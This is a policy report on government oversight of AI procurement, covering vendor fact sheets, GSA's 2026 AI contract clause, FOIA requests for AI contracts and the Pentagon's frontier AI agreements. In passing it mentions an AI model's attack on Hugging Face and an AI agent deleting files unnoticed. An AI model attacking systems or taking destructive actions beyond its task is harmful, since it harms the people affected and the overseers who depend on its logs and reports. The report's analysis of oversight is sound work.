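Vendors were often uncooperative even when a city asked questions. Some would not say whether they would train their models on the city's data or whether their training data included copyrighted material. Others refused to report accuracy by demographic group. Cities also had trouble when vendors added AI to products the cities already used. Some cities could not turn the new features off, and one stopped paying for Zoom because staff were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker.

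Reviewers' power within their city also mattered. Rebecca (a pseudonym), an IT director, refused to buy a product after the vendor told her that information about its model's performance was proprietary. She could refuse because her city required her approval. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and purchases often went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

### Better forms or independent tests

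Some of these failures look fixable with better forms and better-trained buyers. City employees said vendors did not volunteer basic information, and many employees did not know what to ask. One city bought a chatbot without discussing the risk that it would make things up. The fact sheet's questions are also so loose that a vendor can answer one about performance with a figure for time saved. A stricter form could require the name and version of the underlying model, the test set, the measure and the score. Vendors suggested that the form let them choose from a standard list of common models, because so many of them use GPT.

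New York City's law on automated hiring tools sets some precedent for asking more precisely, since it specifies a measure that bias audits must use. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest studying how vendors respond to explicit requirements like this. Training would also help buyers use the answers. A privacy specialist told Johnson's team that her department asked vendors for a statistical measure of accuracy but did not know what counted as a good result.

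However, even with a better form, a small vendor cannot disclose what OpenAI never told it, and a vendor can still choose a favourable test and report the score truthfully. Some of the city employees who met refusals were already asking good questions, and they needed the power to reject the product more than they needed another form.

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that governments should combine fact sheets with independent audits, trials or tests, rather than rely on the sheets for rigorous technical evaluation. The evidence mostly supports this. A buyer could not have verified any of the performance claims on the 39 sheets from the sheets alone, and the vendors had an interest in looking good. But independent testing needs staff and access. In one city, the vendor of a gunshot detection system provided neither performance evaluations nor advice on how to do them, so employees had to invent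 their own measures. Many of the employees interviewed thought vendors should do this work.

Vendors' reports are still useful. A drone company told one city where its system was inaccurate, and the city changed its rules to keep the drones out of those places. Written answers also give agencies claims to test, and M-26-04, unlike the voluntary fact sheet, lets federal agencies tie payment to some answers. Vendors may also refuse the federal government less often because it is a bigger customer than any city.

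How much an agency can rely on the vendor depends on the question. A better form should be enough to find out which model a product uses and whether the vendor keeps the agency's data, at least if a false answer has consequences. Agencies need to test claims about accuracy on their own work, which M-25-22 already gives them the right to do. Dangerous capabilities are harder to check, because a benefits office has no one who can judge whether a model could help design a pathogen, and it would make little sense for every agency to hire someone who can. A specialist government body could test each frontier model once and share the results with the agencies that buy it, much as FedRAMP does with security reviews. M-24-18 allowed for this by letting agencies accept the AI Safety Institute's test results, and M-25-22 no longer mentions it but does not forbid it.

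## GSA's proposed contract clause for AI

OMB can tell agencies what to ask of AI vendors, but vendors have to do only what their contracts require. In 2026 GSA wrote a standard clause, 552.239-7001, that puts many of OMB's demands into contracts. GSA published a first draft on March 6 and a revised draft on June 17, and adopted the final clause at the end of September. The clause matters for oversight mainly because it requires vendors to report some changes to their models, and M-25-22 leaves that reporting optional.

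### How one clause binds many sellers

Government contracts consist largely of standard clauses, and regulations specify which ones the contracting officer inserts. Under the March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), officers were to insert the clause in all solicitations and contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities".

GSA can also add a clause to existing contracts. From time to time it "refreshes" the terms of its schedule and sends every seller the same amendment, called a mass modification. The law firm Bradley (2026) says sellers have 60 days to accept it, and warned that companies accepting the AI clause without analysis would probably lose their chance to negotiate. Once a seller accepts, agencies' later orders carry the new terms.

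Under the March draft, the clause overrode any conflicting policy or commercial agreement from the contractor or the company behind the AI. JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* describes this as a departure from GSA's effort, over about a decade, to match commercial software terms. A single agency would struggle to get a frontier developer to accept such a change, but GSA has a better chance because it controls a sales route to many agencies.

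The contractor is often a reseller, so the draft also made the contractor responsible for the developer's compliance with the clause. A reseller of Claude would have needed Anthropic to accept terms that Anthropic had not negotiated. GSA's later revision did not fully solve this problem. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) note in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that some AI providers have no contract with the government and may not know they are supporting one.

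The clause covers only GSA's contracts, so it does not reach DoD's direct agreements with OpenAI and the other frontier developers.

### The March draft

GSA released the draft soon after the administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* points out. The dispute behind that order was about whether a developer could limit how the government used its model, and the draft would have settled the question in the government's favour. Contractors would have had to grant an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, the AI also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a vendor's discretionary policies.

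GSA added that vendors would not have to retrain a model or change its weights. According to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), the rule would instead have affected the filters and other guardrails that run while a model is answering. For example, a developer might have had to switch off a filter that stops its model from writing attack code, but could have left the model's trained tendency to refuse unchanged.

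Under the disclosure rule, the contractor had 30 days after the award to tell the agency's contracting officer about every AI system it used in the work. The contractor also had to report whether any of these systems had been changed to comply with rules other than the federal government's, such as a state or foreign law. The draft did not require the contractor to disclose the model's version.

GSA wanted those systems to be American. The draft defined American AI as AI "developed and produced in the United States" and banned any component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. Read literally, the ban could have excluded an American chatbot that contained one piece of open-source code written in Germany.

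Under the draft clause, the government would own everything its staff put into the AI, everything the AI produced, and any custom version of the model built for it. The vendor would keep the base model but could not use government data for training or marketing. Its employees could look at the data only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident. These rules would protect agencies but also make it harder for a developer to check whether officials were breaking its usage policy. Since the draft banned using the data to improve any model, a developer that caught a hostile prompt might not have been able to train a better filter on it.

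AI that reasons in steps, looks up information or acts as an agent had to keep a summary of what it did along the way. If the product chose between several models, the summary had to include the choice and the reason for it, so an official could have found out which model answered a particular question.

The proposed clause gave contractors 72 hours to report a confirmed or suspected security incident to the contracting officer and to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They then had to send daily updates until they resolved the incident, and keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days. GSA took its definition of an incident from federal information security law, which is about threats to information and computer systems, so the clause probably would not have covered a chatbot that wrongly told thousands of people they were ineligible for benefits.

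The draft had several rules for model changes:

- Before replacing a model, the contractor had to make a reasonable effort to let the government use the old and new models side by side, for 30 days if the new one was a major version and 15 days if it was minor.
- Within seven days of identifying a change that materially increased bias, weakened guardrails or made the answers worse, it had to report the change and explain how it had evaluated it.
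- It had to give 30 days' notice before a planned material change to what it had disclosed about its AI systems, or before bringing in a new AI provider.

An agency and a vendor could agree to weaken these rules in an individual order, because the draft let them revise the sections on model changes and on data and licences.

The neutrality section required the vendor to use "commercial efforts" to keep the AI truthful and nonpartisan, and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma the AI should not favour. If an agency ended the contract because the vendor broke this rule, the vendor had to pay reasonable costs of removing the system.

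The same section let the government test the deployed AI at any time with its own benchmarks, which it could keep secret. The tests could cover safety and anything else the government chose, so this testing power may have been the most useful part of the draft for overseeing a frontier model. Agencies could also request system cards, known limitations and other information they needed to evaluate the AI's risks. But they could not disclose a vendor's confidential documents unless the law specifically required it.

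### What GSA changed in June

GSA had planned to add the clause to its schedule in a spring refresh, but it delayed the rollout and extended the comment period to April 3 (Howard, Maynard and colleagues, 2026, *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*). Companies had objected to the draft's broad scope, the licence, the ban on foreign components and GSA's use of an informal process to make such a large change.

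In June, GSA published a revised draft in the Federal Register and renamed it to focus on "data within large language models". The comparison below relies on Pullin and colleagues, Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) and Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* for the June terms.

| Subject | March 6 draft | June 17 draft |
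|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for "AI capabilities" | Narrowed to language models that process government data, except in common commercial products or when incidental to the purchase |
| Contracts covered | GSA schedule | Widened to all GSA-administered contracts |
| Disclosure of AI used | Within 30 days of award | Within 120 days of starting work, unless the contract sets another date; must also name the companies behind the model |
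| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors must "maximize" use of US-controlled models; incidental foreign components allowed if they pose no security or foreign-control risk |
| Licence | Any lawful government purpose | Narrowed to the work defined in the contract or order |
| Ban on refusals under vendor policy | Yes | Removed |
| Trade secrets | No exception | Source code, model weights and trade secrets exempt from disclosure |
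| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" | Tightened: contractor must "ensure" it |
| Liability for removal costs | No cap | Capped at a percentage of contract value that the contracting officer sets in advance |
| Chance to fix a neutrality breach before termination | None | Added, with written notice and an explanation |
| Duties of other companies in the supply chain | Contractor answers for every provider | Separate clauses for developers, operators, integrators and service providers |
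| Changes to terms in an individual order | Allowed for some sections | Only with the contracting officer's written authorization |

The rules on incident reports, training on government data and traceable reasoning stayed much the same. According to Venable, the incident rule now covered incidents affecting the handling of government data. OpenAI would therefore have had to report its models' attack on Hugging Face only if the attack affected that data.

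The trade secret exception does little harm to oversight, since an agency could not do much with model weights. The longer disclosure deadline does more harm, because an agency could complete a three-month trial before the contractor had to name the model, unless the contract set an earlier date. The exemption for common commercial products also created a gap in oversight, because many employees use frontier models through their office software.

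### The comments and GSA's answers

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. Palantir wanted it to withdraw the rule. As Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Microsoft and Nvidia were also among the companies that objected to the neutrality principles and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but wanted a clearer scope and a phased start. It also called the duties on developers of open-weight models unworkable. These developers publish their models for anyone to download and may not know that a contractor is running one for the government.

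Nvidia's Bruce Andrews proposed that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," and GSA largely adopted this. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. This is fairer to open-weight developers, but it could release a frontier developer from the clause. If Amazon hosts Claude for an agency and Anthropic never handles the agency's data, Anthropic may have no duties under the clause, and the contractor would have to find out about model changes some other way.

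In a joint letter, the civil society groups Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), EPIC, Upturn and CDT also made the neutrality rule one of their main objections. GSA responded by removing most references to "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. Tillipman told Will that the changes reflect how unworkable the original requirement was, though an executive order limits how far GSA can retreat from it.

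The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, said she did not know exactly what that meant and worried that officials could use it to reject content they disliked. CDT's Anex-Ries thought the final wording left officials some room to pressure a vendor, but much less than the drafts had.

GSA told reporters that it had used the comments to reduce duplicate compliance work, clarify definitions and make the clause more workable for commercial companies. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, still thought parts of the clause could discourage companies from selling to the government.

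Some of the final changes favour the government. The clause now explicitly covers document and productivity tools in which a language model is a material feature, which should close most of the gap for office software. It also lets the government suspend a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem. GSA set the cap on removal costs at 25% of the affected order, so a vendor with a $2 million order could owe at most $500,000.

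GSA also defined a new category, "government usage context". It covers records that exist because the government used a model and that either reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. Tillipman had suggested a similar test to protect sensitive information. But an agency's total token use could reveal its workload, so a vendor may now hesitate to publish even that figure.

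### Where the clause stands

The clause took effect on October 19, 2026 as a class deviation, which lets GSA depart from its published regulations for a whole category of contracts. It will remain policy until GSA rescinds it or makes it permanent through formal rulemaking, which would include another round of public comment. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) described the rulemaking as a future step as of November 27.

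A vendor has to follow the clause only once it is in their contract. GSA must put it in new contracts, but contracting officers can choose whether to amend existing ones. GSA planned to add it to schedule contracts in a refresh on November 6, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. If GSA kept to that date and gave sellers 60 days to accept, they have until January 5, 2027, so many schedule contracts probably do not contain the clause yet. GSA expected its new OneGov agreement with OpenAI to start 18 days before the clause took effect, so that agreement may also need an amendment.

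### A new model behind the same chatbot

Suppose an agency orders a benefits chatbot from a reseller. A year later, the developer replaces the model behind it with one that is slightly better at answering questions about benefits and far better at breaking into computer networks. The filters are as strict as before.

Under the March draft, the reseller would have had to try to give the agency access to the new model and its documentation before retiring the old one. For a frontier model, the documentation would probably include a system card with the results of hacking tests. Reading that card would have been the agency's best chance to learn about a new hacking ability. The agency would have had 30 days if the new model was a major version and 15 if it was minor, but GSA did not define either term, so the reseller would have had room to choose between them.

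The duty to give the contracting officer 30 days' written notice was less certain to apply, because it depended on what the reseller had disclosed after the award. A reseller that had listed only the chatbot's brand name could argue that the AI system had not changed. The new model was better at something dangerous, but the seven-day report would not have been due. GSA had written that rule to catch models that get worse, and the new model was no more biased, no less guarded and no less accurate than the old one.

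The June draft was clearer. It would have required the reseller to notify the contracting officer at least 30 days before adding, replacing or materially changing a language model, whatever the product was called. The reseller would also have had to report a change within seven days of finding that it might raise safety concerns. A reseller could reasonably argue that the seven-day rule did not apply if a model became better at hacking but its filters stayed the same.

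The 30-day rule would have changed how developers release models to the government. If the June draft had been in force when OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 to agencies on July 10, 2026, OpenAI would have had to notify contracting officers by June 10, before the model's public release on July 9. If it had given notice only on July 9, agencies could not have used the model until August 8.

The final clause requires the seven-day report only for changes that increase bias, weaken guardrails or degrade answers, so the more capable model would not trigger it either. But according to Zava, the clause also includes access to successor models and the right to test them. As under M-25-22, a benefits office would have little reason to test for hacking ability. A specialist government lab could do so. Under the March wording, though, it would have tested the chatbot as configured for the agency, with its filters,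 and might have underestimated the underlying model's hacking ability.

The public would probably not learn of the replacement under any version. Under both drafts, the notice goes to the contracting officer, and the March text did not require that officer to pass it on to the agency's security staff, its Chief AI Officer or Congress. The developer would presumably announce the new model, but readers would not know that the benefits chatbot now ran on it. Neither the award data nor the inventory would have to show the change.

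In June, GSA asked commenters whether the clause dealt adequately with foreign-controlled models, where a change could "covertly affect Government Data, outputs, or decisions". An American developer can also change a model without the public noticing. GSA could make these changes visible with little effort by publishing each replacement notice, without any confidential details, once the new model is public. For now, an outsider who wants to see a notice has to suspect that it exists and ask for it.

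## Requesting AI contracts under the Freedom of Information Act

Anyone who suspects an agency has received notice of a new model can request that notice under FOIA. Requesters do not have to be American or explain why they want a record. The law covers executive branch agencies but not Congress or the federal courts.

### From request to lawsuit

FOIA gives access only to records that already exist. A requester can't make an agency answer the question "Which model do your staff use?" and has to describe documents that would contain the answer, clearly enough for staff to find them. For the $2 million chat assistant, a good request might ask for:

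- the order and all its amendments, identified by the number in the award data
- the vendor's terms and usage policy, if the order incorporates them
- any notice that the vendor was adding or replacing a model
- the agency's own test results, and any the vendor supplied
- reports of incidents involving the assistant

The agency has 20 working days to decide what it will release, and can take ten more in "unusual circumstances", such as having to collect a large volume of records. The records can arrive after the decision. A requester with an urgent need can ask for expedited processing, but offices respond to these requests differently. In March 2024, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sent the same request about AI at the National Security Agency (NSA) to three offices. According to the ACLU's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024), the NSA and the Office of the Director of National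 Intelligence refused to expedite it. The Department of Defense's inspector general agreed to expedite it but warned that it might still miss the ordinary deadline.

Large requests can take much longer. In a case about the cost-cutting unit DOGE, OMB missed a release date because of the 2025 shutdown and then planned to release 500 pages a month, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Oversight v. U.S. Department of Government Efficiency*. At that rate, a 5,000-page file would take ten months.

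Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan signed in 1987, usually requires agencies to notify a company before releasing records that may contain its confidential information, give the company time to object, and explain in writing if they overrule the objection. The company can then file a "reverse FOIA" suit to block the release. The requester has no comparable chance to answer the company's objections before the agency decides.

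The agency then blacks out whatever it considers exempt. It must release the rest of the document if it can reasonably separate it from the exempt parts, so one exempt paragraph does not justify withholding a whole contract.

A requester who disagrees with an agency's decision has at least 90 days to appeal within the agency. If the agency makes no decision by the deadline, the requester can sue without appealing first. An agency can therefore hold off a lawsuit for longer by refusing on time than by ignoring the request, because the requester must appeal a refusal before suing.

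In court, the agency has to justify each thing it withholds, and the judge decides afresh whether it may do so. The agency normally submits sworn statements and an index of the withheld documents. The judge can also read the documents in private.

### What agencies can withhold

Five of FOIA's nine exemptions matter most for AI contracts.

Exemption 1 lets agencies withhold properly classified information. Judges usually defer to an agency's predictions of harm to national security, and an agency can sometimes refuse even to confirm that a record exists. This exemption is likely to matter most for models on classified networks, which may also be missing from award data.

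Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects from disclosure. One such statute bars agencies from releasing a company's proposal in a competitive purchase unless the resulting contract includes or incorporates it. Requesters may therefore be unable to obtain a vendor's safety promises if those promises appear only in its proposal.

A separate law protects what companies submit when they seek other transaction agreements with DoD, whether or not they compete for them. For five years after DoD receives the material, nobody can use FOIA to compel the release of a proposal, its supporting documents, or a business plan or technical information submitted in confidence. OpenAI signed its agreement in June 2025, so its proposal could stay protected until about mid-2030, when the models it describes will be obsolete. The law does not protect the agreement itself. The Intercept's *AI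 Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that DoD has released more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, of contract paperwork from its deals with four frontier developers.

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency gets from someone outside the federal government. The Supreme Court made it much broader in 2019 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The case began when the Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food stamp payments. Since 1974, courts had generally required the government to show that releasing such information would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private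 and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The court left open whether the assurance is always necessary. Three justices would still have required some genuine harm.

A developer might give an agency an unpublished report on its attempts to make a model misbehave. Before 2019, a requester could have argued for the report's release on the grounds that competitors would gain little from it. Now the developer can oppose release mostly on the grounds that it has kept the report private. That argument would not work for a system card published on the developer's website.

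Under Exemption 4, it also matters who tests the model. If the agency runs the test, the results generally don't come from an outside company, although they may include details that do. If the vendor runs the same test, it can call the results confidential. M-25-22 allows either arrangement, so an agency that leaves testing to the vendor may give up the public's best chance of seeing the scores. Contract terms can strengthen the vendor's claim. GSA's March draft barred agencies from disclosing a vendor's confidential documents unless the law specifically required it, and a vendor could cite that term as an assurance of privacy.

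Exemption 5 protects internal deliberation, such as drafts and advice that officials exchange before a decision. It could cover a memo that recommends one chatbot over another, but not the signed contract. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) claimed that the exemption also covers AI prompts and "deliberative AI input" when it withheld over 100 documents about DOGE's use of AI to find housing regulations to change or eliminate. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, an advocacy group, objects that HUD had no apparent precedent or Justice Department guidance for this claim.

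HUD's argument has some merit when an employee asks a chatbot for help with a draft, since the prompt may reveal what the employee was thinking. It is weaker when an agency applies one set of instructions to a whole body of regulations, because those instructions are more like an office procedure. The public also can't judge the AI's recommendations without knowing what officials told it to look for.

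The most relevant part of Exemption 7, which covers several kinds of law enforcement records, protects investigative techniques, as well as guidelines whose release could help people evade the law. ICE could plausibly use it to withhold the signals that raise a tip's ranking. It would have more trouble explaining how disclosing the software's price or a ban on using it against protesters would help criminals.

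Since 2016, even when an exemption applies, agencies may withhold a record only if they reasonably foresee that releasing it would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. A letter from the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2024) explains that reviewers should consider the record's "age, content, and character". Some trial courts have used this condition to restore part of the harm test that the Supreme Court removed from Exemption 4.

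### What requesters have received

Agencies sometimes black out nearly everything in the documents they release, even when a contract is small and unclassified. The Air Force Research Laboratory paid $109,490 to Ask Sage, a company that provides generative AI to the military, for a project listed as a "Generative AI Acquisition Accelerator". 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages* reports that the technology publication requested documents about the work and received many pages that were completely blacked out. The public procurement record had already listed the supplier, price and title, but 404 Media still couldn't find out what the project was for.

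Journalist Sam Biddle got even less from DoD. In March 2018 he asked for records on how its Algorithmic Warfare team, which ran Project Maven, had used Google's technology. Project Maven used AI to analyse drone footage, and Law360 (2023) describes the records as concerning Google's role in it. DoD took 11 months to respond, found about 5,000 pages and withheld all of them.

When Biddle sued, DoD argued that the records would reveal capabilities and vulnerabilities in its approach to developing AI. It relied on a statute that protects information about weaknesses in its critical infrastructure. The statute mentions explosives storage and site vulnerability assessments, for example. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Milner v. Department of Defense* notes that the statute also requires DoD to weigh the public interest in disclosure.

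Judge Timothy Kelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia was unconvinced by DoD's argument. In his *Memorandum Order* of September 13, 2024, he observed that an "approach" is not usually considered infrastructure. DoD had not identified the infrastructure in question or explained how anyone could use the records to damage it. It had explained in two sentences why it could not release even part of a document.

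In this ruling, Kelly denied both sides' motions and let DoD try again, provided that it raised every exemption it wanted to use. He could have ruled that DoD had forfeited the exemptions it had held back, but declined because national security might be at stake. He did not order DoD to release any pages, although people sometimes describe the ruling as a victory for disclosure. It came six and a half years after the request, long after Google had left Project Maven.

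The ACLU sued much sooner, seven weeks after its request. It had asked for the NSA's recent plans and studies on AI, including a 60-day study of generative AI, and any assessments of the effects on privacy and civil liberties. It had also asked for a classified 2022 report by the inspectors general of DoD and the NSA evaluating the agency's use of AI. None of the three offices had released anything when the ACLU sued.

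The Department of Defense's inspector general has since posted a copy of the 2022 report in its FOIA reading room, according to the office's web page *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The page gives no date or reason for the release, so the ACLU's suit may not have prompted it. The page still describes the report as classified, so the public copy is presumably redacted, but the release shows that classification does not always keep a whole document secret.

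Democracy Forward, a legal nonprofit that often challenges the Trump administration, has requested records from several civilian agencies. In one suit, the group seeks records on how HUD used AI to propose repealing regulations, how the State Department used it to monitor student visa holders, and whether either department used it to decide which employees to fire.

Another suit, against OPM, GSA, HUD and OMB, asks for the inputs and outputs of AI systems that helped review or rewrite regulations. In the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's *Answer* (2026), the four agencies admitted that they had not decided any of the requests when the group sued, though they denied violating FOIA. GSA had taken two months to acknowledge the request it received.

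Democracy Forward obtained a HUD presentation about SweetREX, an AI tool that would review every HUD regulation and recommend whether to keep it, delete it or delete part of it. According to FedScoop, lawyers would then check the recommendations and agency staff would make the final decision. The presentation explains how officials planned to divide the work between people and AI in more detail than an inventory entry has to. Other records showed that the Department of Veterans Affairs was using AI to find guidance documents to repeal, and that its chief AI officer had said the department had very few AI experts.

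A request by the watchdog group American Oversight suggests that contracts may be easier to get than emails. In June 2025 it asked several agencies for their agreements with Palantir and for officials' emails to or about the company. Ten months later, when it sued five of them, only the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had released anything. According to American Oversight's *Complaint* (2026), the IRS had sent 619 redacted pages in response to the part of the request about contracts and was still processing the rest. A requester who mainly wants a contract's terms may do better to ask for the contract alone.

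| Lawsuit | First request | Suit filed | Records released | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biddle v. DoD | March 2018 | 2023 | None of about 5,000 pages by September 2024 | Probably in talks or releasing records, June 2025 |
| ACLU v. NSA and others | March 2024 | April 2024 | None before the suit; a copy of the 2022 report is now public | Probably in talks or releasing records, June 2025 |
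| Democracy Forward v. HUD and State | March 2025 | 2025 | None before the suit; HUD has since released some AI records | No step listed after the complaint, March 2026 |
| Democracy Forward v. OPM and others | June 2025 | October 2025 | No decisions before the suit | Agencies denied violating FOIA, January 2026 |
| American Oversight v. CDC and others | June 2025 | April 2026 | 619 redacted pages from the IRS | Complaint filed, April 2026 |

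The status of the first two cases comes from Mealey's *Parties* (2025), a legal news report on two suits about AI at DoD and the NSA whose descriptions fit Biddle's and the ACLU's cases. It said that the parties were still negotiating over the requests or that the government had begun to produce records.

These examples show that a requester may need a lawyer and several years to obtain AI records. Vendors can replace a frontier model within months, so even a successful request may produce records about a system that the agency no longer uses. The examples can't show how often requests succeed, because people tend to sue and write articles when an agency has been slow or unhelpful.

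### Which uses of AI leave a record

FOIA is of little use if the agency never kept the record. On August 21, 2026, the National Archives, which oversees federal record-keeping, told agencies which materials they must preserve when they use AI. Its memorandum, *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), says that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Whether the material is a record depends on what the agency does with it, such as whether officials rely on it in a decision, share it with colleagues or store it in an agency system.

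Under the guidance, documents about buying and operating AI are records covered by existing retention schedules. Agencies must generally keep contracts and payment records for six years after the final payment, and test records for five years after the system is replaced or retired. Requesters therefore have several years to ask for a contract or the agency's test results.

FOIA is less certain to cover records of employees' daily use of AI. A prompt is probably a record if an employee saves it in an agency system and shares it or uses it for official business. But an agency has not necessarily "received" a conversation stored only on the servers of a commercial service such as ChatGPT or Claude. An employee's private notes and unused research results are probably not records.

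The most important rule for oversight concerns audit trails, which log what people ask an AI system and what it answers. According to the National Archives, keeping such a log inside the AI system does not make it a federal record. It becomes one if, for example, the agency captures it and uses it to investigate an employee.

This is sensible for most chatbot use, since agencies would otherwise have to preserve millions of requests to shorten an email. But it could destroy evidence of failures that nobody has noticed yet. If a benefits officer asks a chatbot about a claim and disregards the answer because it contains a dangerous error, the exchange would probably not be a record, even though a hundred such errors would be a good reason to stop using the chatbot. If an AI agent deletes files and nobody investigates for months, the log of its actions may be gone by then.

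Even official records may not be kept for long. An agency can destroy a "transitory" record, one it needs for less than 180 days and not for legal or financial reasons, as soon as it is no longer useful. It can destroy an "intermediary" record once it has produced the document the record helped create. An agency might therefore destroy a prompt and a first draft when it finishes a report, leaving no sign of how much of the report the AI wrote.

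FOIA has its own definition of an agency record, which depends largely on whether the agency created or obtained the material and controls it at the time of the request. A log could therefore be open to a request even if the National Archives would not require the agency to keep it. A requester who wants such logs should ask early. Agencies could also keep more than the rules require, especially for AI agents that can change files or send messages without approval.

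### What should stay secret

Agencies and vendors have good reasons to keep parts of an AI contract private. A description of how a vendor separates agencies' data could help someone break in, and the exact wording that gets past a model's filters would help people misuse it. A foreign military could exploit a report showing that a targeting system fails in fog. Companies may offer less, or decline to bid, if they expect competitors to see their methods and prices. Some vendors that filled in the GovAI Coalition's fact sheets held back answers for this reason.

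These reasons are much weaker for use restrictions. A clause that forbids domestic surveillance does not reveal how a model works, and frontier developers already publish their general usage policies. OpenAI announced that DoD's use of its models had to be consistent with its policies, so it evidently did not consider the existence of limits secret. The public needs the contract's wording to check such an announcement. If a clause mentions a secret mission, the agency can black out that part and release the rest.

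Test results need more care, because releasing the full details carries different risks from releasing a summary. An agency could publish the model's version, the date of the test, who ran it, what it measured and the overall score. In the example of the benefits office with 500 private questions, claimants would learn how often the chatbot was wrong, and the questions could stay private. FOIA does not allow an agency to withhold a poor score just because it is embarrassing.

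Summaries of dangerous capabilities usually seem safe to publish too, since developers' own system cards often report how well a model can hack without including working attacks. Military test results are riskier to publish because a low score on a particular task can reveal a weakness. DoD has a strong case for withholding those scores, but a much weaker one for withholding whether anyone tested the model.

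Agencies could settle many disclosure questions before anyone files a request. A contract could state that its use restrictions and a summary of test results will be public, and list the details that will stay confidential. The vendor would then know before bidding what it was agreeing to disclose, and could hardly claim later that it had supplied the summary under an assurance of privacy.

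## The Pentagon's agreements with frontier AI companies

DoD has not published the terms of its agreements with frontier AI developers. Since June 2025 it has signed agreements with the leading US companies, expanded the work and cleared their models for classified networks, usually announcing each step in a few paragraphs. The fullest public account of the terms comes from documents that a news organization obtained through a lawsuit.

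### Four prototype agreements in 2025

OpenAI signed first, in June 2025. A month later, the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) listed three more awards in almost the same words. All three match OpenAI's agreement in form, in their $200 million ceiling, and in the amount obligated at signing, just under $2 million. None of the notices identifies a product.

One of the July notices lists the seller under an unfamiliar name, AIQ Phase LLC, of San Francisco. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025) identified the four winners as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so AIQ Phase is almost certainly the name under which Elon Musk's xAI signed. The award record, copied in HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590015*, describes the work as "FRONTIER AI AIQ PROTOTYPE". A search of the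 record for "xAI", or for the company's model, Grok, would find nothing.

The length of the agreements is also unclear from the notices. They give an estimated completion date of July 2026, but Anthropic described its agreement as lasting two years, and HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014* gives an end date of July 2027.

Officials added little when reporters asked. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*, an unnamed official said OpenAI would "prototype agentic workflows to address our hardest challenges". In agentic workflows, AI carries out a series of steps with some independence. An OpenAI spokesperson said the applications had not been decided and could involve all of the company's services. The spokesperson also said the project was structured to lead to a possible production agreement, and that OpenAI's policies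 prohibited the use of its services to develop or operate weapons.

Drawing on a Google blog post, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms* reported that Google's offer included its own chips for training AI, a product for running AI agents, and computing infrastructure in the continental United States. DoD's notice contained none of these details.

In its July announcement, DoD disclosed that it had other sources of frontier AI besides the four agreements. Military commands could already use many of the latest generative models through an Army service powered by Ask Sage, and DoD had built models into data platforms such as Maven Smart System. Even complete copies of all four agreements would therefore not cover all of DoD's access to frontier AI.

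### The move to classified networks

DoD launched GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work, in December 2025. In January 2026 it issued a new AI strategy, which included powers to remove internal barriers, according to *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Lee, Barna and colleagues, 2026). DoD also began to renegotiate the prototype agreements so that the models could run on classified networks.

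Anthropic would not sign an agreement with the Department of Defense (DoD) without contractual bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. DoD responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that bars a supplier from some or all government work. Among its competitors, xAI reached an agreement in February, OpenAI on February 27 and Google in April.

Most of what the public learned about the February 27 agreement at the time came from the company. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), a post that uses DoD's newer name, quotes two paragraphs of the contract. They let DoD use the system for all lawful purposes, with several limits:

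- The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or DoD policy requires human control.
- It may not take over other high-stakes decisions for which the same authorities require human approval.
- DoD may not use it for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, or for domestic law enforcement unless the law permits this.

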